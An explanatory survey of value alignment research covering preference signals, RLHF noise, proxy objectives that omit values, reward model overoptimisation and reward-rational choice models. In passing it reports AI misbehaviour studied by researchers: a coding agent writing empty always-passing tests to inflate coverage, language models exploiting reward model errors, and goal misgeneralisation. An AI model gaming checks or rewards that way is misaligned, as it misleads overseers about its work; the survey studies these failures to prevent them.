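# Communication channels between people and AI systems in value alignment

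## The channel between a person's preferences and an AI system

Value alignment is the problem of making AI systems act according to what people want and value. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) divides it into a technical problem, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what people intend, and a normative problem, which values to encode. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They propose treating alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous systems, because abstract values have to be expressed in many different settings.

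Technical researchers mostly represent what a person wants as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour. A system given this rule can look for behaviour that scores well. But nobody can read the rule directly from a person's mind, so the person has to give a signal, for example by choosing between two options, demonstrating a task, writing a sentence, setting an objective or pressing an off-switch. The channel is everything between the person's preferences and the evidence the system receives about them, including the wording of the question, the options on the screen and the buttons available for an answer. The objective the system is given is called the proxy objective, and it may omit or distort what the person wants.

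One widely used channel is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. Annotators compare two responses and mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices and can then score responses that no annotator has seen. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The annotators may not be the people the system later serves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a response follows the instructions, and do not report what they would want as users.

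### One preference on its way to the system

Suppose a traveller wants a quiet, cheap trip and leaves the booking to an AI system. The system shows her a hotel on the main square for €70 a night and a guesthouse on a side street, three kilometres out, for €80. She imagines a night in each, prefers the guesthouse and taps it. The only signal the system receives is the tap, which shows that she chose the guesthouse while the hotel was on offer. The system uses this to revise its estimate of her reward function. It doesn't receive her reasons, which would show that quiet is worth at least €10 a night to her.

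She judges the guesthouse from listings that have photographs but no sound, and she sees only two of the several hundred rooms that the system searched. If the search passed over a quieter room at €65, her approval is sincere but misleading. This is partial observation, in which a person judges behaviour without seeing all of it. LaCroix gives the example of a customer who orders groceries online and cannot watch the grocer pick them. The customer wants fresh food, but the grocer may want to get rid of whatever is close to expiry. The signals a person gives about the rooms she was shown will not reveal whether the search missed a quieter one, so someone has to inspect the search itself.

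Judgements are also noisy. The same traveller might tap the hotel on another evening. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, and in about 20% of the pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave a plain greeting and its stock reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. If these errors were purely random, collecting more signals would cancel them out. But the researchers found a systematic difference in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. No one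 has yet tested whether a system trained on the filtered ratings would behave better. Detecting the noise is easier, because a designer can repeat a question some weeks later and compare the answers.

The signal may be unable to convey what the person cares about. Suppose the booking system records only price and distance from the centre. Its estimate cannot include quiet but must still account for the tap on the guesthouse, and distance is the only recorded attribute that could favour the guesthouse. The system therefore gives distance a positive weight and next time books a cheap motel beside a motorway, ten kilometres out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, treat omission as the normal condition, because people care about more attributes than they can list for a machine. The essay *Why is human-AI communication an important research topic?* attributes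 the problem partly to the medium, because numerical rewards and labels for low-level actions do not let people convey abstract ideas that they could easily put into words. Many users now instruct AI systems in ordinary sentences, but RLHF still relies on comparisons and ratings. Omissions tend to show up as repeated mistakes with a common theme, which the person could easily name but has no way to enter.

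A traveller who knows that the system learns from her may also misreport her judgement to influence what it learns. She would pay €90 for a silent room, but she rejects everything above €60 because she hopes to train the system to look for bargains. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which annotators who believed that their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil a norm in it. The sign of misreporting is that people's answers change once they learn what the answers are for.

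In the last step, the system infers a reward function from the taps it has received. To do this it needs a model of the person, an assumption about how preferences produce signals, and if that assumption is wrong it will misread them. Suppose the system shows the traveller two mornings, one in a pleasant garden and one on a crowded train to a silent village, and she picks the train because of where it leads. If the system assumes that people score only what happens within the morning, it learns that she likes crowded trains. More taps of the same kind will make the system more confident in that estimate without making it more accurate, whereas they would reduce an error caused by random noise.

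Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare this common assumption, that people add up the rewards within a segment of behaviour, with two others: that people judge how good the decisions in the segment were, or how much the segment improved the prospects. They then tried to get people to judge in the way each assumption prescribes. Training participants to do so worked well, although in a follow-up they failed to carry one of the prescribed ways over to a new task. Changing only the question's wording also affected the answers, clearly for some combinations of assumption and setting but not for others. Designers can therefore adjust the channel through wording, which can bias the estimate if they overlook it.

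### The proposal to study the channel

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a robot whose proxy objective covers only some of the attributes that a person cares about. They prove that, under certain conditions, the robot eventually makes the person worse off than before, and that this loss has no limit. They close by suggesting that later work cover uncertainty about preferences, limits on human rationality, and the preferences of several people at once. They are also optimistic that research into the "properties and limitations of the communication channel" will yield insights for value alignment and for AI in general. They give this proposal one sentence, and do not define a channel or set out a method for studying one.

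In the model, the robot's only link to what the person wants is the objective she gives it, and a person who could express all her preferences would face no misalignment. The model treats every form of interaction as human actions that transmit information and thereby change the robot's objective, so a new instruction and a press of the off-switch both count as signals. In this model, then, misalignment begins with something the person wanted but did not convey. But a remedy need not let her communicate more. One that the paper examines is a robot that leaves each unmentioned attribute as it was, which protects her no matter how little she managed to convey.

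Much of this argument depends on the assumptions that the person has a fixed reward function before any exchange begins and that the robot pursues whatever objective it receives. There are serious reasons to doubt both.

### Preferences that form during the exchange

Talk of a channel suggests that something exists at one end and travels to the other. Psychologists have long questioned whether preferences are like that. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of evidence that equivalent ways of asking produce systematically different answers, and concluded that people often construct a preference in the course of being asked. In one experiment, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, players met pairs of bets like this one:

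| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips |

The safer bet and the long shot are both worth nine chips on average. Players chose between them, picking each about equally often, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the players who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic attributes this reversal largely to the form of the answer, arguing that people who name a price start from the sums in the bet and adjust too little for the odds. A system that learned from choices and one that learned from prices would produce opposite rankings for the same player, even if both calculated correctly.

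Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this criticism to alignment research. They argue that a preference is only a ranking of options, which people work out from their reasons and values. A system that has only the ranking cannot tell how to extend it to new cases. People may also be unable to rank some options when the values at stake are too different to trade off. Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, drift, adapt to what is available, or deliberately take up a new way of life. If the traveller comes to enjoy noisy cities after a year of bookings, it is unclear whether the system should serve her old taste or her new one, particularly if its own bookings caused the change.

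Part of the reply is that the problem varies with the setting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept learned reward functions in narrow contexts where people know how to weigh one consideration against another, such as travel planning. The traveller with her €10 for quiet is therefore a favourable case. For general-purpose assistants, they recommend aligning the system with the standards a good assistant ought to meet, and treating people's judgements as data about those standards. The channel would then have to carry standards instead of preferences, but it would still be needed, because standards also reach the system through ratings or written principles, and people can omit or misread a standard as easily as a preference.

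Preferences can also be constructed to varying degrees, and this can partly be measured. Ghafouri and colleagues expect a real preference to stay stable over time, survive rewording, predict what the person does, and fit with related attitudes. They applied such tests to 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given the same response clearly different scores. They classified 25 as no preference at all and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model. All 44 cases were already known to be inconsistent, so these proportions do not show how common constructed preferences are among ratings in general. The tests also cannot detect when an annotator consistently answers a different question from everyone else, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

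Slovic reports that two later experiments eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have had stable underlying preferences that emerged under the right conditions, or the market may equally have trained them to be consistent. The difference matters because a channel can distort a preference only if that preference already exists. Where it does not, a designer can still ask which way of putting the question yields answers that people stand by later, but can no longer measure the error against a fixed reward function, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do. The objection therefore limits what the study of channels can achieve, but it also makes their design more important, because in such cases the question helps determine what the person will want.

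### Understanding a signal and acting on it

The other assumption is that the system acts on its estimate of what the traveller wants. It might estimate this correctly and still book something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this by definition, because their robot increases the proxy objective as far as it can and stops when it receives the off signal. Real training doesn't guarantee this behaviour. In RLHF, the reward model contains the estimate but the language model acts, and developers can only train the language model towards high scores in situations that come up during training. In other situations it may pursue something else, even if the channel is perfect. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

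The gap can also exist without any misunderstanding. In one of LaCroix's examples, a car owner wants only the necessary repairs, but the mechanic would rather run up the bill. The mechanic may know exactly what the owner wants. Similarly, if a booking system favoured hotels for their commissions, clearer signals from the traveller would not close the gap.

To help locate the fault, a tester can ask the system which of two rooms the traveller would choose and compare its answer with the room it books. A wrong prediction suggests a fault in the channel or in the model of the person, while a correct prediction followed by a wrong booking suggests a fault in how the system acts on what it knows. The check is imperfect because predicting is also a behaviour, and a system with other aims could have reason to give a wrong prediction.

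This objection succeeds against the claim that a good channel is enough for alignment. But the proposal itself claims less, and a system that faithfully pursues a wrong estimate needs a better channel, even if it needs other things too. LaCroix draws on the economists Laffont and Martimort to argue that information matters even where aims conflict. They study cases in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. If neither has private information, the principal can write a contract that fully controls the agent, however different their aims. On this view, conflicting aims cause harm through what the principal does not know, and the remedy is information that flows back from the system to the person. But a contract works only on an agent that responds to its terms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly require, for their own interactive remedy, that the robot not hinder the person's attempts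 to change its objective. A clearer signal does not guarantee this, because the requirement concerns what the system does after the signal arrives.

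## What it costs to leave a value out of the objective

A system that pursues exactly the objective it receives can still do harm if the objective leaves something out, even when the person can replace that objective whenever she likes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how large that harm can get, using a model in which a person can change the world only through a robot.

### The model

The person cares about L attributes of the world, and a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. Her utility function, the model's term for her reward function, turns the list into a single score that rises whenever any attribute rises. Because resources are scarce, not every state is feasible. A constraint function, C, measures how far a state goes over budget, and only states where C is zero or less are feasible. Raising any attribute raises C. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

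The proxy objective depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it increases with each of those J. The robot changes the world gradually, moving through feasible states, and in the long run raises the proxy score as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot does this, so their results do not depend on which optimisation method it uses.

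They prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles into a final state at the end of this process, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy score, so the state would not be final. The robot doesn't need an aim that conflicts with the omitted attribute, because treating that attribute as a source of resources is enough.

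### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy objective.

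Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system replaces a plain chronological ranking, which scored 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being. If the system raises the two mentioned attributes equally and takes equally from the other two, it passes through these states:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
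| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective raises utility at first, because the old ranking neglected revenue and engagement. Utility peaks at 20, the highest value the constraint allows, and then falls. In the last step, the system gives up two units of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 of a unit of revenue and engagement. The loss stops only because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, and utility ends 1.9 below its starting point.

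### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 covers the case in which the minimums are much lower. It concerns a condition called compactness: for any level of utility, the set of states that the constraint allows and that reach at least that level must be compact. Here, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, it will either violate the constraint or bring utility below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy objective and every level of utility, however low, the robot will end up at or below that level if the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

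Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when maximising a proxy is harmful and illustrates the theorem with a small example. A person values happiness, x, and beauty, y, and her utility is x + y. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy objective includes only happiness. However much beauty the system sacrifices, happiness cannot exceed about 4.32. If beauty cannot fall below 0, the system stops at a utility of about 4.25. If the minimum is −10, it stops at about −5.7, and if the minimum is −100, at about −95.7. Each further unit of beauty sacrificed adds almost no happiness, so it lowers her utility by almost a full unit.

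Compactness does not guarantee that leaving out a value does harm, because trading that value away may always be worthwhile. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy objective includes only y. Each unit of x that the system gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much to the person. Leaving x out therefore does no harm, whatever the minimum value of x.

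Neth has two objections to the theorem as an account of when proxies fail. First, it doesn't establish whether the minimums are low. In the first example, where the minimums are zero, a person who starts at (2, 2) goes from a utility of 4 to 4.25, so the incomplete objective leaves her slightly better off. If she starts at (3, 3), her utility falls from 6 to 4.25. Second, compactness rules out every utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Squeezing x + y into a score between 0 and 1 changes neither the person's preferences among states nor the corner where the system ends, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

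Neth's alternative, Balance, concerns the feasible states that are best for the person. If some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum in all of those states, Theorem 1 implies that the system cannot settle in any of them. This conclusion is weaker than unlimited loss, but it requires much weaker assumptions. The practical question for a designer is therefore how far each omitted attribute could fall. Setting a floor can raise utility substantially. If an outside rule kept diversity and well-being at 4 or above, the recommender would end at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), with a utility of 19.7 instead of 14.1.

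An objective that includes every attribute can also leave the person worse off. If the designers include all four but give revenue and engagement ten times the weight of the others, the system ends near (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), where utility is 15.5, still below the starting point. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for cases where the feasible states are bounded. If the person is badly off in even one state where no attribute can rise unless another falls, some proxy objective rewards every attribute she values and still leads to that state. Their example is a restaurant system whose objective rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The proof shows that such objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it does not show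 how likely training is to produce one.

### When to send a new objective

The recommender's designers would like to stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), but the proxy score doesn't indicate when the system has reached it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a quantity that indicates this, the sensitivity of an attribute, which is the utility gained by raising the attribute slightly divided by the resources used. In the example, raising any attribute by one unit adds one unit of utility. Raising an attribute at level s uses resources at the rate 2s, so its sensitivity is 1/(2s).

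At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement, which the objective mentions, and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, which it omits. Moving resources from the omitted attributes to the mentioned ones therefore gains about seven times as much as it loses. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, so moving more resources brings no further gain. By (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7), the sensitivity of the mentioned attributes has fallen to 0.08 and that of the omitted ones has risen to 0.13, so every further trade does harm. The person should send a new objective as soon as an omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as the mentioned ones.

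She therefore never has to convey all her values at once, as long as she can convey the few that matter most at the moment and replace them later. But she still has to compare all the attributes she cares about in her own mind, and it is doubtful that she can if she could not list them in the first place. People may find it easier to notice that something has become scarce than to name it beforehand, but the model does not cover this.

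### Three remedies and what they require

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that the objective leaves out. Every gain in the proxy score is then an equal gain in utility, because nothing else changes. In the recommender example this is safe but achieves nothing, because with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, the remaining resources allow only 1 each for revenue and engagement, which the old ranking already delivered. The remedy helps only when some resources are unused. From (1, 1, 5, 5), which uses about half of the budget, the system could go straight to (5, 5, 5, 5). It is harder for a robot to avoid disturbing attributes that nobody has told it about. Researchers have tried limiting how much the robot changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

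Alternatively, the person can check the current state at regular intervals and either keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, this does not guarantee any gain. A robot that merely raises the proxy score might add 0.01 to revenue while destroying all the diversity, which would cut utility from 16 to about 9 before she could react. If she judges each policy by its worst possible outcome, her best policy is to switch the robot off at once, which leaves utility unchanged.

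Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as it must to raise a mentioned one. They prove (Theorem 3) that if the person mentions the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, every efficient change that raises the proxy score also raises her utility, provided the robot stays close enough to the state she started from. If she repeats this, her utility keeps rising as long as the robot moves slowly enough to stay in the safe region between updates.

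The gains can end too early. An efficient recommender might take everything it needs from diversity and leave well-being unchanged, reaching (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7) with a utility of 19.4. Three attributes are now equally sensitive, but the objective can include only two. Whichever two the designers choose, the system might increase them by reducing the third, so Theorem 3 no longer guarantees an improvement, even though a utility of 20 is still achievable.

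Combining the two remedies removes this obstacle. Under Proposition 5, the person mentions the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), she mentions revenue and diversity, and the system moves to (5, 1, 5, 7), where utility is 18. She then mentions engagement and well-being, and the system moves to (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure always converges to a state that is best for her if utility is concave and C is convex. Roughly, this means that each further unit of an attribute is worth no more to her than the last and uses at least as many resources. But the procedure needs the assumptions of both remedies, so the robot must be able to leave unmentioned attributes alone, and the person must see the state and update the objective in time.

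### Testing the assumptions

In the model, the robot infers nothing about what the person leaves out. Today's language models infer a good deal, because their training gives them some prior knowledge of what people value. A system could also treat the stated objective as evidence of what the person wants rather than as definitive. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a simple request carries unstated requirements, such as respecting a privacy boundary, meeting an accessibility need or avoiding a catastrophic mistake. The models could discover these requirements by exploring a simulated environment, and the best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. The assumption that systems infer nothing is therefore too pessimistic, but in February 2026 a user could not rely on even the best of these models to fill in what she left out. Models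 released since then may do better. Failing a scenario is also much milder than the outcome predicted for the robot, which drives the missing attribute to its minimum.

The other assumption is that the person can see the state and respond in time. Suppose the recommender adds one unit to revenue and one to engagement each week. Utility peaks after four weeks and is back to 16 after six. A team that reviews the system every four weeks will stop it at the peak. If a better algorithm doubles the system's speed, the same team will find at its first review that diversity and well-being have been at zero for almost a week. Faster systems therefore need more frequent reviews, or someone has to slow them down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about fixed objectives that score only outcomes. Under the paper's conditions,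 a sufficiently capable system that pursues such an objective tends to cause a catastrophe, whereas limiting its capabilities by the right amount both prevents this and produces valuable results. The same is true of the recommender, since a system too weak to get past (5, 5, 5, 5) would have been ideal.

Repeated updates also have a counterpart in RLHF, where developers can rerun the whole process with comparisons of the latest model's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds to test whether repetition reduces overoptimisation, in which a language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors and raises its score without improving its responses. Repetition did reduce overoptimisation, but with most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every method.

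Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far worked far better than the alternatives, so a channel's old signals are worth keeping. When the researchers carried the language model over from one round to the next, it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so correcting the objective does not necessarily undo what a system learned from the old one. Restarting from the original model was more robust but left less room for improvement. The experiment was small, with a language model of only 410 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human annotators.

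### Errors in a learned reward

The reward model in RLHF has no explicit list of attributes, but it too can omit or misrepresent what people want. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) calculates the loss from such errors. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the language model before this stage of training. The penalty is a number, λ, multiplied by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It works somewhat like the remedy of leaving unmentioned attributes alone, because it discourages changes that don't increase the reward.

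Carried out perfectly, this training multiplies the base model's probability of each response by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the reward model scores a response too high by N, that response gains an extra factor of exp(N/λ) before rescaling. This factor grows very quickly as λ shrinks.

Consider two responses that the base model gives equally often. The good one deserves a reward of 1 and the bad one a reward of 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives the bad one 1.5. The table compares the average reward that people intended with what they get:

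| λ | Trained on the intended reward | Trained on the faulty reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With a strong penalty, the error hardly affects the model, but the rest of the training hardly affects it either. With a weak penalty, the model gives the bad response almost every time. These figures apply to training that reaches the exact optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on summarisation and safety tasks, and both fell well short of that optimum. The formula therefore does not directly predict the size of the gap in a real system.

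They also prove an upper limit on the gap, which depends on λ and on the average size of the reward model's errors over the base model's responses. A small average can still be misleading when the penalty is weak, because optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction that has four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. Their faulty objective matches people's judgments of the three safe settings but gives the collision the top score. A random check of the settings would find agreement 75% of the time, but a system that maximised the score would crash the trains. By contrast, if a proxy objective is never wrong by more than 0.1, maximising it gives a result at most 0.2 below the best possible under the true objective. Designers should therefore look for errors in the optimised system's behaviour, not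 only in a sample of ordinary behaviour.

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the damage. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so a hundred models would leave roughly a tenth of the gap left by one. But the proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic errors to later work. An omission is a systematic error, because if annotators could not judge some quality of the responses, every reward model trained on their comparisons will omit it, however many are averaged. The format of the signal can also cause errors in all the models at once. A comparison records which response the annotator preferred but not by how much, and they also show that a reward model can fit the comparisons perfectly and still misjudge the size of the difference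 by an arbitrarily large amount.

### How the fault shows

The fault becomes visible when the proxy score keeps rising while independent measures of what people want begin to fall. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this as the usual course of RLHF with a fixed reward model. The learned reward almost always rises, while the true reward rises at first and then often declines. To observe this cheaply, researchers commonly use a much larger reward model in place of human judges, as Wolf and colleagues did.

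In the recommender example, the proxy score rises in every row of the table, so designers who watched only revenue and engagement would see nothing wrong. A survey of well-being would show a fall from the first week, but that alone would not prove harm, because the gains in revenue and engagement outweigh the lost well-being until total value peaks. The designers need to measure total value, for example by asking users whether they would rather have last month's ranking back. They have to keep that measure out of the objective, because it stops being an independent check once the system optimises it.

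The same symptom appears in software. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent told to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. The agent writes tests that run every line, check nothing and always pass. Coverage climbs towards 100%, but if a developer deliberately breaks the program, none of the tests fail.

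## Describing a channel: what the person could have said

A coding agent that writes empty tests to raise coverage treats the developer's target as a definition of what she wants. To treat the target as evidence instead, the agent would need to know what else she could have asked for. Her request for coverage reveals something about her priorities if she could have typed any request, but not if she picked it from a menu with a single entry. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalises this point by treating every signal as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options and the person does not think of herself as choosing.

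### From a signal to an estimate

In this formalism, a designer first specifies the choice set, C, which contains everything the person could have done at that moment, including what she did. The designer then specifies the grounding, ψ, which maps each option to the system behaviour it stands for. A reward function scores behaviour, so it cannot score a sentence or a button press until the grounding has translated it. The Boltzmann model completes the description by giving the probability of each choice:

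P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The left side is the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from C. On the right, r(ψ(c)) is her score for the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum over every option c′ in the choice set makes the probabilities add up to one. β is her reliability. When β is zero she picks at random, and when it is large she almost always picks the best option. If an option could stand for several behaviours, the formula uses their average score.

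The system knows c and wants r, so it applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r)

Here P(r) is the probability the system gave r before the signal arrived, and ∝ means that the system rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a traveller cares about either speed or price, and the system assigns each a probability of 0.5. It offers her a fast trip and a cheap one. The trip that suits her scores 1, the other scores 0, and β is 2. She picks the cheap trip with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, if she cares about price, and with probability 0.12 if she cares about speed. If she picks the cheap trip, the system's probability that she cares about price therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

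Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that people settle for good-enough options, so their choices fall short of the best score by some amount on average. Many patterns of error would produce the same shortfall. The Boltzmann formula describes the least predictable of them, so it adds no further assumption about how people err. This makes it a sensible default but doesn't show that people err this way. A wrong β will also distort the estimate.

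The formula also implies that a signal carries information only about things that differ between the options, because anything that adds the same amount to every option's score cancels out of the fraction. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, her choice can show that she wants the robot off the rug, but not whether she cares about the goal. If she instead demonstrates one of those paths, she does show that she cares about the goal, because she could have demonstrated a path that stops short.

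### Seven kinds of signal

The table applies the formalism to seven kinds of signal. For simplicity, the last column lists the reward functions that each signal would exclude if the person never erred. With a finite β, the signal makes them less probable but does not exclude them.

| Signal | Choice set | Grounding | Reward functions it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two options shown | The option itself | Those that score the other option higher |
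| Demonstration | Every behaviour she could have shown | The behaviour itself | Those that score any other behaviour higher |
| Correction, such as a push on a robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push | Those under which another push gives a better path |
| Off-switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned | Those that favour carrying on |
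| Sentence | Every instruction that suits the task | All behaviour consistent with the sentence, equally likely | Those under which another sentence gives better behaviour on average |
| Stated reward | Every reward function she could have written | What the system does with it in the situations she tested | Those under which another stated reward works better there |
| State of a room as found | Every state people could have left it in | The past behaviour that could have led to that state | Those under which the behaviour behind another state scores higher |

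The last row concerns people who may not have meant to communicate. If a robot finds a spotless carpet beside a worn path, it can infer that people have been walking around the carpet and that it should do the same. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) argues that such evidence is particularly useful for working out which side effects people want to avoid. This evidence can therefore supply some of what a person leaves out of a written objective.

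Researchers still use the formalism. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and the off-switch. But a designer can easily get the grounding wrong. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a system according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so they ground a thumbs-down in the behaviour the person had expected. The signal then means that the expected behaviour would have been better, whereas the obvious reading treats it as a low score for what the system did. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use the formalism for comparisons and corrections but train their reward model to predict numerical ratings directly. They computed those ratings from a known reward function, so expectations could not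 affect them, as they might affect ratings from real people.

The person's beliefs can affect the grounding too. In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), two people judge unfinished paths partly by what they expect the robot to achieve afterwards, and only one of them believes the robot can move through walls.

When a person communicates in sentences, the choice set prevents absurdly literal readings. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water." But a person who wanted the robot to stay still could have said so, and her choice of a different sentence makes that interpretation unlikely.

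### The choice between kinds of signal

If a person can use more than one kind of signal, the kind she chooses is also informative. If a traveller cancels a booking she could have edited, that suggests no available edit would have made the trip acceptable. Jeon and colleagues model this as two choices, first of a kind of signal and then of a signal within that kind, and give each choice its own β.

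A test of the idea used a simulated robot that crosses a grid containing lava. The simulated person can correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction leads through the lava, so she switches the robot off. A robot that considers only the off-switch learns that stopping is better than carrying on. If it also considers the corrections she didn't use, it learns that stopping is better than those too, and becomes more confident that lava is bad. In another layout, she corrects the path even though she could have switched the robot off, which shows that reaching the goal matters to her.

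The extra inference improved the robot's later behaviour, but it depends on the person having a reason to choose one kind of signal over another. When the simulated person picked a kind at random, a robot that looked for meaning in her choice formed badly mistaken beliefs. As long as she chose with moderate care, it made little difference whether the robot knew exactly how careful she was. Jeon and colleagues also note that some kinds of signal take more effort than others. A person may press the off-switch because correcting a heavy robot arm is difficult, and a designer who ignores this will infer too much from her choice.

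### When the system is wrong about the options

In the earlier example, the system became 88% confident that the traveller cares about price. Suppose the fast trip was sold out. The choice set then contained only the cheap trip, and she would have taken it with probability 1 whatever she cared about, so the system's confidence should stay at 50%. If the system does not know that the fast trip was sold out, its confidence will still rise to 88%, and after three such bookings it will reach 99.8%, even though the bookings gave no evidence about what she cares about.

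Freedman, Shah and Dragan study this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packet is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger bag concludes that she likes flashy packets and high prices. An option belongs in the choice set only if the person was able to consider it, so the cheaper bag should be left out even though the shop stocked it.

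To measure the damage, they simulated people who demonstrate a route across a grid with patches of lava. The person picked the best route from her real choice set, while the robot interpreted it using a different one. Regret is the true reward that the robot loses by acting on this interpretation instead of the one based on the real choice set. Freedman and colleagues tested each kind of error on six randomly generated pairs of choice sets in each of four grids:

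| How the assumed choice set is wrong | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| It omits options she had | Yes | 0.04 |
| It adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| It does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| It adds options she lacked | No | 0.23 |
| It does both | No | 2.06 |

Negative regret means the mistake helped. This can happen in the sold-out example too. If the traveller does care about price, the system's unjustified confidence brings it closer to the truth.

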